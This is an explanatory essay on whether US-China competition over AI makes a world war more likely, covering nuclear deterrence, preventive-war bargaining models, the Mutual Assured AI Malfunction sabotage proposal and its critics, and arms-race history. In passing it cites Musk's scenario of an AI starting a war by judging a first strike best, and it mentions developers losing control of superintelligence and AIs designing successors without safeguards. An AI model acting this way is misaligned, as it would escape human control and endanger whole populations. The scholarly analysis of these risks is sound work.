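# Whether Great-Power Competition over AI Makes a Third World War More Likely, and Who Would Gain from AI and Nuclear Leadership

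## What the question means and how nuclear deterrence works

The United States and China compete to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and each has nuclear weapons that could destroy the other's cities. For about a decade politicians, executives and scholars have argued over whether that competition makes a third world war more likely. They also disagree about what the leading country would gain. Some expect it to dominate the rest, while others think a rival with nuclear weapons could still refuse its demands.

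Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Competition could end in a war that leaves every participant worse off, and a lead in AI could make a country much richer without any fighting. But the questions are strongly linked in one way, because a government that believes the winner will take everything has a reason to use force before it loses.

### From two remarks in 2017 to an "AI race"

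On September 1, 2017, Russian President Vladimir Putin said of AI in a talk to students at the start of the school year, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer, 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018, Texas National Security Review) credits that speech with moving AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics.

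Three days later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Gajanan, 2017, *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III*). Putin's remark was about who would gain from AI, while Musk's was about war, and neither man gave much of an argument. Musk added that an AI, rather than a head of state, might start the war if it calculated that striking first was the most likely way to win. That would require a government to have let an AI control weapons, but it would not strictly require an AI race.

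Scholars have since expressed Putin's idea in more precise terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and keep that position. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Karl Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts have attributed to AGI: weapons and cyberattacks that no other state can withstand, defences that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. The first two would directly affect nuclear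 deterrence, while the other two might make a country dominant in other ways but leave its rivals' nuclear arsenals intact.

Policy debates now commonly use the word "race" for AI. An AI race is competition between states to lead in AI, whether or not their governments direct it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to avoid "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, though they accept that states could run an arms race in its military applications. People writing policy proposals have been less careful with the nuclear comparison. Hatz cites a 2024 call for a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and a 2025 scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the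 threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any one state from trying to dominate through superintelligence. In June 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote that the language of "winning the AI race" dominated many policy discussions in Washington (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Xiao writes from the Chinese side of the rivalry, but she grants that no major power wants to fall behind.

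As of December 2026, American companies have the strongest models and Chinese companies are some months behind. Xiao and colleagues report that the two countries' leaders agreed in May to launch a dialogue on AI.

### A clash, a war and a world war

A great power is a state able to fight a major war far from home. Today the great powers are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. In a limited clash, two of them might sink a ship or sabotage a data centre and then stop. In a full war, each would commit its main forces against the other. A world war involves several great powers fighting one another across more than one region, so a war between the United States and China alone would not necessarily become one. In *Old Wars Future Wars*, Nye counts ten "general wars" in roughly four centuries, meaning wars that involved most of the major powers and caused heavy battle deaths.

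Writers on AI often mix these scales. Musk spoke of a world war. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts an international crisis "or worse", and Mueller asks about any hostilities that would not otherwise occur. The size of the risk depends heavily on which scale is meant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a limited clash over AI is 20 percent, that one clash in four grows into a full war, and that half of those wars draw in other great powers. The chance of a world war by this path is then 2.5 percent, an eighth of the chance of a clash.

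Mueller's phrase "not otherwise" adds a second condition, that the war would not have happened without competition over AI. The United States and China could fight over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller notes that either might then bomb the other's AI industry to weaken it. Attacks on data centres would therefore not prove that the AI race caused the war. To show that the race raises the risk, one has to compare the world with a similar one in which the two countries compete less over AI, and nobody can observe that world.

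### Why a weaker state can deter a stronger one

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making the expected result look worse than leaving things alone. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening retaliation. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He pointed out that the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan by August 1945 without nuclear weapons, given enough time and persistence. But in earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army first. In the First World War, the Allies could not do decisive harm to German civilians until they had beaten the German army, and the Germans faced the same obstacle in France. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities within hours, even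 while losing on the battlefield.

That changes what military strength can achieve. James Fearon, another political scientist in Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea as his example. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive against a determined great power. Fearon thinks North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and he observes that the United States has not been able to force it to disarm despite having a far larger arsenal.

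The threat works only if the weapons can survive an attack. Schelling illustrates this with two gunfighters in a Western town who can each certainly kill the other, though only the slower one dies. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, had already made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), when many people assumed that nuclear weapons had more or less abolished large wars. He wrote that to deter an attack, a state must be able to "strike second", which means retaliating with forces that have survived the attack. An attacker hopes for a disarming first strike, one that destroys or disables so much of the rival's nuclear force that the retaliation would be bearable.

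States protect a second strike mainly by basing weapons in different ways, so that no single method of attack gets them all:

- Missiles in silos, which are hardened underground tubes, can launch quickly. An attacker knows where they are, but has to hit each one precisely.
- Mobile launchers carry missiles by road, as in Russia and China. They are easier to damage than silos, so their safety depends on the attacker not finding them.
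- Submarines hide missiles at sea. The American government regards them as the part of its force most likely to survive.
- Bombers are exposed on the runway, but crews can disperse them or get them into the air on warning, and a government can call them back.

The United States has three of the four, lacking only mobile launchers on land. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this "triad" came about because each military service wanted part of the nuclear arsenal, and the Department of Defense only later argued that the different kinds of basing complemented one another. The argument is still sound, since a breakthrough in tracking submarines would not make bombers in the air easier to destroy. No treaty now limits these forces, because New START, the agreement between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

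### How few weapons are enough

Wohlstetter set out six requirements for a retaliatory force, and failing any one of them would spare the attacker effective retaliation. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation.

A defender can deter a first strike even if most of its warheads would fail. Suppose it has 200 warheads, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of surviving the attack and then exploding over its target. On average, four would do so, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. A leader considering a first strike would therefore have to accept the probable loss of several cities, even though about 98 percent of the defender's warheads would fail.

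This calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', so an attacker would look for a way to make many fail together. If a cyberattack stopped the order to retaliate from reaching anyone, all 200 would fail. If a new sensor revealed every submarine at once, a large part of the force would be lost. Most of the serious arguments that AI could undo deterrence are about shared failures like these.

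The number of weapons also matters, as Wohlstetter showed in reply to the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that the ten aircraft were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater, and found that each had about one chance in a million of surviving an attack. He added that quite modest civil defence might keep the damage from ten delivered bombs within tolerable limits. His figures belong to the age of bombers, but the point holds for any small force that an enemy can find, because a few weapons deter only if they can survive an attack and reach their targets.

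Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Either side may try to soften this condition through damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from retaliation with measures such as missile defence and shelters. The other side then tends to build more weapons or develop new kinds. Fearon suggests that worry about American missile defences helped lead Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

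Fearon and Wohlstetter disagree less than they may seem to. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would let a state disarm a nuclear rival that has based its forces well and keeps adapting them. Wohlstetter warned that adapting takes sustained effort and money, and that governments may neglect it. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI could improve the attack faster than a threatened state can repair its defences.

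Nuclear-armed states can still fight each other even when deterrence is secure. Fearon writes that nuclear weapons turned great-power conflict from a wrestling match into an auction. The stronger side can win a wrestling match even if it cares less about the stakes, but in the auction each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Neither can safely march on the other's capital, but they can still fight over something like Taiwan, each hoping the other will back down first, and the escalation can get out of control.

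### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state may strike first for either of two reasons. In a preventive war, it attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even if the rival isn't planning an attack. In a pre-emptive war, it attacks because it thinks the enemy is about to. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, whereas preventive war usually is not.

He considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race. A government that sees a rival nearing AGI, and expects to be at its mercy afterwards, might bomb the rival's data centres or sabotage its chip factories while it still can. The rival could promise never to abuse its future strength, but that may not prevent an attack, because nothing would enforce the promise once the rival was strong. When a bargain fails for this reason, it is called a commitment problem.

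Pre-emption is a risk once a crisis has begun. If two states each believe their missiles would not survive an attack, each has a reason to launch first, and each knows the other does too. AI could increase this fear even if no one wants a war, for instance by making submarines or mobile launchers easier to find.

Mueller argues that a rival's progress in AI is not enough to cause a war. It must give some leader a motive to use force, and that leader must decide that the gains outweigh the losses. Both steps depend on what leaders believe. Fearon may be right that a disarming strike is not feasible, but a frightened government could still act as though one were a month away.

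### What anyone can observe

No one has seen a war between two nuclear-armed great powers, or a state with a decisive lead in AI. Fearon points out that forecasts of such events rely on models and simulations built on many assumptions, with no real data to test them against, and that it would be hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts were any better.

The evidence is therefore indirect. Theorists can work out when a rational government would choose war, but not whether a particular government will reason that way. Historians can study past wars and arms races, but Nye's ten general wars all began before any country had a nuclear weapon. Engineers can estimate how hard it is to find a submarine or stop a warhead, though nobody can rehearse an attack on an entire arsenal. Researchers who study shelters start from measured effects of blast and radiation and then have to guess how a society would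 fare afterwards. In exercises, people make choices under pressure, knowing that no one will die. Researchers can run a language model through the same crisis hundreds of times, but its choices are weak evidence about what a president would do. Actual incidents had real stakes, but none on record led to a world war. Forecasters estimate the probability of a world war directly, but their estimates are hard to check. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of war by some date and none has begun by then, the true probability could have been 10 percent or 2 percent.

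## Theory: when an expected shift in power leads to war

### Why bargaining can fail

Theorists who study war start from a puzzle that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever result it would produce, yet states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The stronger would win a war 70 percent of the time, and each side would suffer losses of 0.1 from the fighting. The stronger state then expects 0.6 from a war and the weaker expects 0.2, so both would prefer any split that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8.

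Part of Fearon's answer is that states know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and have reasons to bluff about it. If each side in the example believed it would win 70 percent of the time, each would demand at least 0.6, and no division of 1 could satisfy both. AI may make this kind of mistake more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that tests of them are often inaccurate. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers had already broken into its systems.

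The other relevant part of the answer is the commitment problem. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that an expected shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Better intelligence would not prevent such a war, because neither side has misjudged the other.

### A worked example of the commitment problem

Suppose two states compete for a prize, such as control of a region, that is worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war today with probability p₁, but its rival will be stronger by the second period, when that probability will have fallen to p₂. A war today settles who holds the prize in both periods, and fighting reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

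If it attacks now, the declining state expects 2p₁ − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for the first period, worth 1. In the second period the rival only has to match what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is p₂ − c, or zero if fighting would not be worth it. So the declining state attacks if

2p₁ − c > 1 + max(0, p₂ − c)

Suppose p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.1 and c is 0.1. Attacking is worth 1.3 and waiting is worth at most 1, so the declining state attacks. Both states would prefer a deal in which the declining state kept 0.7 of the prize in each period. It would get 1.4, and its rival would get the share it could expect from a war without the losses of fighting. But by the second period the rival would have a 90% chance of winning a war, and nothing would make it hand over the 0.7 it had promised.

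Attacking becomes less attractive as the cost of war, c, rises. At c = 0.3 an attack is still worth 1.1, but once c passes 0.4 the state does better by waiting. In this example, a state attacks only if it has a better than even chance of winning today. A weaker state stays at peace however bad its future looks, because its rival can concede enough for now to prevent an attack.

Nuclear weapons raise c. If the declining state values the cities it would lose to retaliation at 20, even a 2 percent chance of retaliation brings the expected cost c to 0.4, ignoring the other costs of war. At that level, the attack stops being worthwhile. Once c is above 1, no chance of winning is high enough to justify attacking, since even certain victory is worth only 2.

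Fear for national survival, by contrast, makes an attack more likely, because it makes waiting worse. Suppose that losing also ends the state's independence, which it values at 5, and that waiting makes this loss certain. Waiting is now worth 1 − 5, or −4. Attacking carries a 30 percent chance of the same loss, so it is worth 1.4 − 1.5 − c, or −0.1 − c. The state now attacks if c is below 3.9, and would accept a chance of retaliation of nearly 20 percent. If its leaders thought subjugation as bad as losing the cities, they would accept 72 percent. Even a state with one chance in four of winning today might attack if c were small.

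These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. People who expect a lead in AI to threaten a rival's survival claim that the loss from waiting is enormous. Those who expect nuclear deterrence to hold claim either that c is even larger than that loss or, as Fearon does in his 2025 essay, that AI would not put a nuclear-armed state's survival at risk.

### Why Burdette and Demelash think an attack unlikely

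Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AGI. They worked through three scenarios and judged that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. RAND published the final version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same conclusion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*). Each has a counterpart in the worked example:

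- The expected shift in the balance of power, which is the fall from p₁ to p₂. A shift is more dangerous if it is large, fast and lasting.
- How well preventive action would work. The example assumes that a war today settles both periods. If bombing a rival's data centres secured only the first period, the attack would be worth 0.7 − c plus whatever the state could still get later. That is always less than the rival could offer for peace, so the state would never attack.
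- What preventive action would cost, which is c.
- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They might expect a war later, or demands so excessive that they would amount to the same thing. This determines how bad it is to wait.

An attack becomes likely only when several of these factors favor it. According to the passages Clark quotes, the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. They would also have to believe that they could use force without setting off a general war that destroyed them. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, a trailing state can hope to catch up.

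Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The worked example suggests why this could be true even though the state without AGI has more to fear. A state that already has AGI may have a high chance of winning a war now and expect to lose that edge once its rival catches up, while the state without it may already be too weak to gain from a war. If so, the leader deserves at least as much attention as the laggard, but much of the literature on AI and war concentrates on the latter.

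Rendall and colleagues add some reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Sabotage might not stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over something as apparently harmless as training an AI. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's leading AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

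Of these points, the one about science fiction is the least likely to hold up over time. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Researchers are no longer the only people who believe that the winner takes everything, though this doesn't mean that a government would go to war over AI. Clark warns that if people who advise governments persuade leaders that powerful AI will transform the world, they may also give those leaders a motive for preventive attack.

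### Is the danger ambiguity or speed?

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about how fast AI should develop. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know that something transformative may be coming but can't tell how advanced their rivals are or how they would react. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow's uncertainty about each other contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through this period faster could therefore be safer, provided rivals can follow one another's progress through evidence such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use.

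Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out, and to predict how an adversary would probably interpret a move. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on what would probably happen next. She concedes that a state that becomes more open while its rival stays secretive could be at a disadvantage.

Brundage thinks the speed itself is the problem. Companies in a hurry take less care, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. As armed forces adopt the technology, he fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates out of control before anyone can stop it. He also fears that a state might attack a rival it believes is close to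 neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The superpowers had years during the Cold War to develop hotlines, doctrines and habits of restraint, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

Kreps and Brundage mostly worry about different causes of war. Kreps's remedy addresses uncertainty, and it could well prevent wars that start from a misreading. It would do much less about the commitment problem, which Powell showed can arise without uncertainty. Transparency might even make that problem worse, because a government that can see its rival will reach AGI in six months has a stronger reason to attack than one that is still guessing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model of competition between AI firms with a similar result. In the model, verifying what competitors are doing slows the race during development but makes the last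 stage, when one of them may pull ahead, less stable.

But the risk of preventive war is probably greatest at an intermediate speed, when one side pulls ahead over months or a few years and the other can see it happening. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if AI took off very suddenly, the state left behind might not notice in time to act, and if it took off slowly, the leader might never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

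Kreps and Brundage also had different timelines in mind. In 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of the time left until AGI have fallen quickly and that many now expect it within a decade. AGI arriving that soon would shorten the ambiguous period Kreps worries about, but it would also make the shift in power faster.

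Mueller's argument that beliefs matter more than real capabilities applies to both of them. In the worked example, p₂ is the chance of winning that the declining state's leaders expect to have later. If they believe their chance will fall to 0.1 when it will really stay at 0.7, and c is 0.1, they attack and expect 1.3, although waiting could have been worth as much as 1.6. Conversely, a real shift that nobody notices starts no wars. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, likewise traces the incentive for preventive war to the belief that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage.

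Leaders' current beliefs therefore matter. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. If Mazarr is right, neither government now expects the kind of shift in power that leads to preventive war. That is reassuring for now, but such beliefs could change faster than arsenals do.

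### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to want to attack threatening AI projects, and they propose a system of deterrence based on that threat, the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) scheme that Hatz cites. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened whether it succeeded or failed. The state could use its superintelligence to dictate terms to everyone else, or it could lose control and might release something dangerous to all. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and since every state can foresee this, all should be deterred from trying.

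*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on a ladder of escalation. Espionage is at the bottom. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might secretly spoil a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly. Above that are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then missile or bomb attacks on data centres. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. According to the paper, physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

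"Superintelligence Strategy" describes MAIM as the default state of affairs because AI projects are so hard to protect. No defence can now stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still damage it during construction. The paper recommends that governments keep data centres vulnerable. States would agree not to fortify them, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They would also build them far from cities, explain in advance how they would escalate against a rival's project, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a centre that only runs a chatbot.

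The main trigger would be what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AIs carry out AI research entirely on their own. The paper describes 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. In the worked example, a recursion would make p₂ collapse, and MAIM is an attempt to stop the recursion from starting.

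### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Critics first doubt that a state could detect the danger in time. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and finds it hard to imagine that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that security at most AI companies is lax, that the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, and that intelligence agencies' job already includes spying on such projects. They make a good case that the facilities can be located, but finding out what is running inside them is harder, which is presumably why the original proposal asks for inspections.

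The threshold for sabotage has drawn more criticism. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that MAIM has no line as obvious as the one in nuclear deterrence, where an attack either has happened or hasn't. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence. He also warns that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond.

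Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line, and that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing. Taking down a power grid is a recognisable event, but AI companies already use AI for some of their research and can hand over a little more each month. Delaney calls this "salami-slicing", and it means the rival never sees a sudden change that would justify an attack.

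The threat of sabotage may also be too weak a punishment to deter a state. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, argued that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success would be worth 10 and a failed attempt would waste 1. A state that compares trying only with doing nothing would try unless it thought the chance of sabotage was above 91 percent. By contrast, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation may be enough to deter.

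Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat of sabotage could push that state toward slower and less risky methods, and make it spend money on protection that would otherwise go to research. If it hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know what it intended. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up some of the original claim. If a sabotage campaign only delays a determined rival, both sides end up angrier and the shift in power is still to come.

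The most serious objection concerns escalation. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race to superintelligence creates these risks with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states agreed steps and a way to signal their limits. They acknowledge that MAIM relies on attacking first rather than retaliating, and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

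That comparison weakens their case. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so attacking it was far less dangerous than attacking China or the United States would be. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when the superpowers were safest if neither could gain by striking first. He proposes that each side disperse and harden its AI facilities, so that nobody is tempted to attack them, and promise not to attack the other's. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centres to stay vulnerable, so that nobody dares to make a bid for dominance. Whether vulnerability helps depends mainly on whether governments would give up the race under threat, and there is no good evidence that they would.

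Delaney estimates the probabilities, taking China as the state that fears being left behind. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works roughly as described. The same estimates give about a 17 percent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That wouldn't always lead to war, since the United States might carry on in better-protected facilities. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, dangerous failures of MAIM would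 not be especially rare.

### Could a leading state promise restraint?

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack into ensuring it would fail, threatening to retaliate, and giving the would-be attacker reasons to prefer peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, concentrate on the first. They want the United States to build an AI industry that could survive attacks, and to prepare defences against whatever new weapons a rival develops with AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine whether the United States could instead reassure its rivals by committing not to "trample" them, meaning to use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states.

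This is an attempt to solve the commitment problem directly, and the authors acknowledge its difficulties. The promise has to hold after power has shifted, when a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and safe from foreign pressure. Intentions also change. A president may sincerely promise restraint, but a successor may not keep that promise, and dominance may look more tempting once it is within reach.

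International relations scholars have long studied how states can make promises believable by attaching costs to them. Patell and Guest go through four kinds:

- A government can tie its hands, for example with a public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.
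- It can pay a sunk cost up front to show that it is serious. This doesn't separate peaceful states from aggressive ones, because a state that plans to trample its rivals has even more reason to pay for the time it needs.
- It can accept a continuing cost, paid in instalments. An aggressive state would pay this too, for the same reason.
- It can pay a cost that it recovers only by behaving well, such as assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word. The authors find this more promising, but the assets would have to be worth more than world domination.

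More ambitiously, the United States could try to make trampling impossible by building AIs that refuse to help with it, but developers can't yet make AIs refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even then, the AIs might produce ordinary scientific advances that someone could turn into weapons without their help, or design successors that lacked the safeguard.

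Patell and Guest acknowledge that these measures would probably fail if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Their argument depends on the rival being uncertain. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample anyone. If Chinese leaders thought each of these three things had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, they would put the danger at one in eight. Reassurance would then only have to lower that probability below the level at which they would risk a war.

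The original worked example, without the added loss of independence, gives some support to this. Suppose the rising state might turn out to be restrained, and would then leave the declining state half the prize in the second period. With c at 0.1, the declining state stays at peace only if it thinks restraint is at least 60 percent likely. With c at 0.3, which might reflect a greater risk of nuclear retaliation, 20 percent is enough. A promise that would not keep the peace by itself can thus help when war is already very destructive, as it is between nuclear powers.

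States can reassure each other most easily while everyone is unsure what AI can do. Reassurance is hardest once one side has clearly pulled ahead, when the other needs it most. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence, and that American assurances would not comfort Russia. That is too strong if it means that assurances have no effect, since governments do respond to changes in risk. But an assurance that stays credible after one side gains a decisive lead would need verification technology that is still at an early stage. It would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent, as an extension of American state power.

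### Why a theory of racing is not a theory of war

Several researchers have built formal models of the AI race, whose results can easily be mistaken for predictions of conflict. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on safety. They choose at the same time, and exactly one gets AGI first. That country receives a large payoff, and the other receives a smaller one because the technology spreads to it. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but produces a riskier AGI.

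A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let coming first be worth 10 and coming second 2. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, and a country that accelerates alone wins 80 percent of the time. A risky AGI costs each country 2, whoever builds it. The expected payoffs are as follows, with the first country's given first:

| | Second country: baseline | Second country: accelerate |
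|---|---|---|
| **First country: baseline** | 6, 6 | 2, 6.8 |
| **First country: accelerate** | 6.8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 4, though each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title, and it explains why two governments might race even when both think racing is unwise. Abraham and colleagues find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When it does not, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

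Neither country in this model can attack the other. Abraham and colleagues mention great-power conflict among the risks of acceleration, so war can enter as a cost but not as a choice. Suppose we add a third option, an attack that is certain to stop the rival's project and leaves the attacker to build a risky AGI alone. Attacking would be worth 10 − 2 = 8, minus the cost of the war. Racing is worth 4, so attacking is better only if the war costs less than 4. The race is equally intense whether the war would cost 1 or 100, so we can't tell from the race alone whether the countries will fight.

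The model also leaves out the fear that drives preventive war, which is that the loser may cease to exist as an independent power. In the model, coming second always has a positive payoff, so the loser still gets a smaller share of the benefits. Someone who accepts Abraham and colleagues' payoffs should therefore expect a lot of racing but little reason for war.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also needs careful reading, because it uses "preemption" to mean investing and deploying before a competitor does, not launching a military attack. Its main result is a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a series of race games to include growing dangers that all the players share, and finds that these dangers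 could create conditions for cooperation.

Policies can affect the race and the risk of war separately. An agreement to slow down could leave both countries with vulnerable data centres and good reasons to suspect cheating. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is not meant to slow the race and would do little to slow it, but it could make war less likely by reducing the chance that an attack would succeed.

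## History: arms races, rising powers and attacks on weapons programmes

### Do arms races end in war?

Political scientists have studied past disputes to see whether countries that race are also more likely to fight, because models of a race can't settle this. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing before 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the two growth rates together, so that a dispute should score high only if both sides had been arming rapidly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

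That is 82 percent against 4 percent. Critics soon found reasons to distrust this gap. Much of it came from the world wars, which Wallace had split into pairs of countries. A war that began as a quarrel between two countries could therefore count as many arms races that ended in fighting. One of his cases was the Soviet Union against Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. His arms race index could also be high when only one side was arming.

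Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the analysis for 1816 to 1970 with different coding. One in four disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with roughly one in eight of the rest. Only three wars followed a build-up, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Almost 77 percent of the wars had no such build-up before them.

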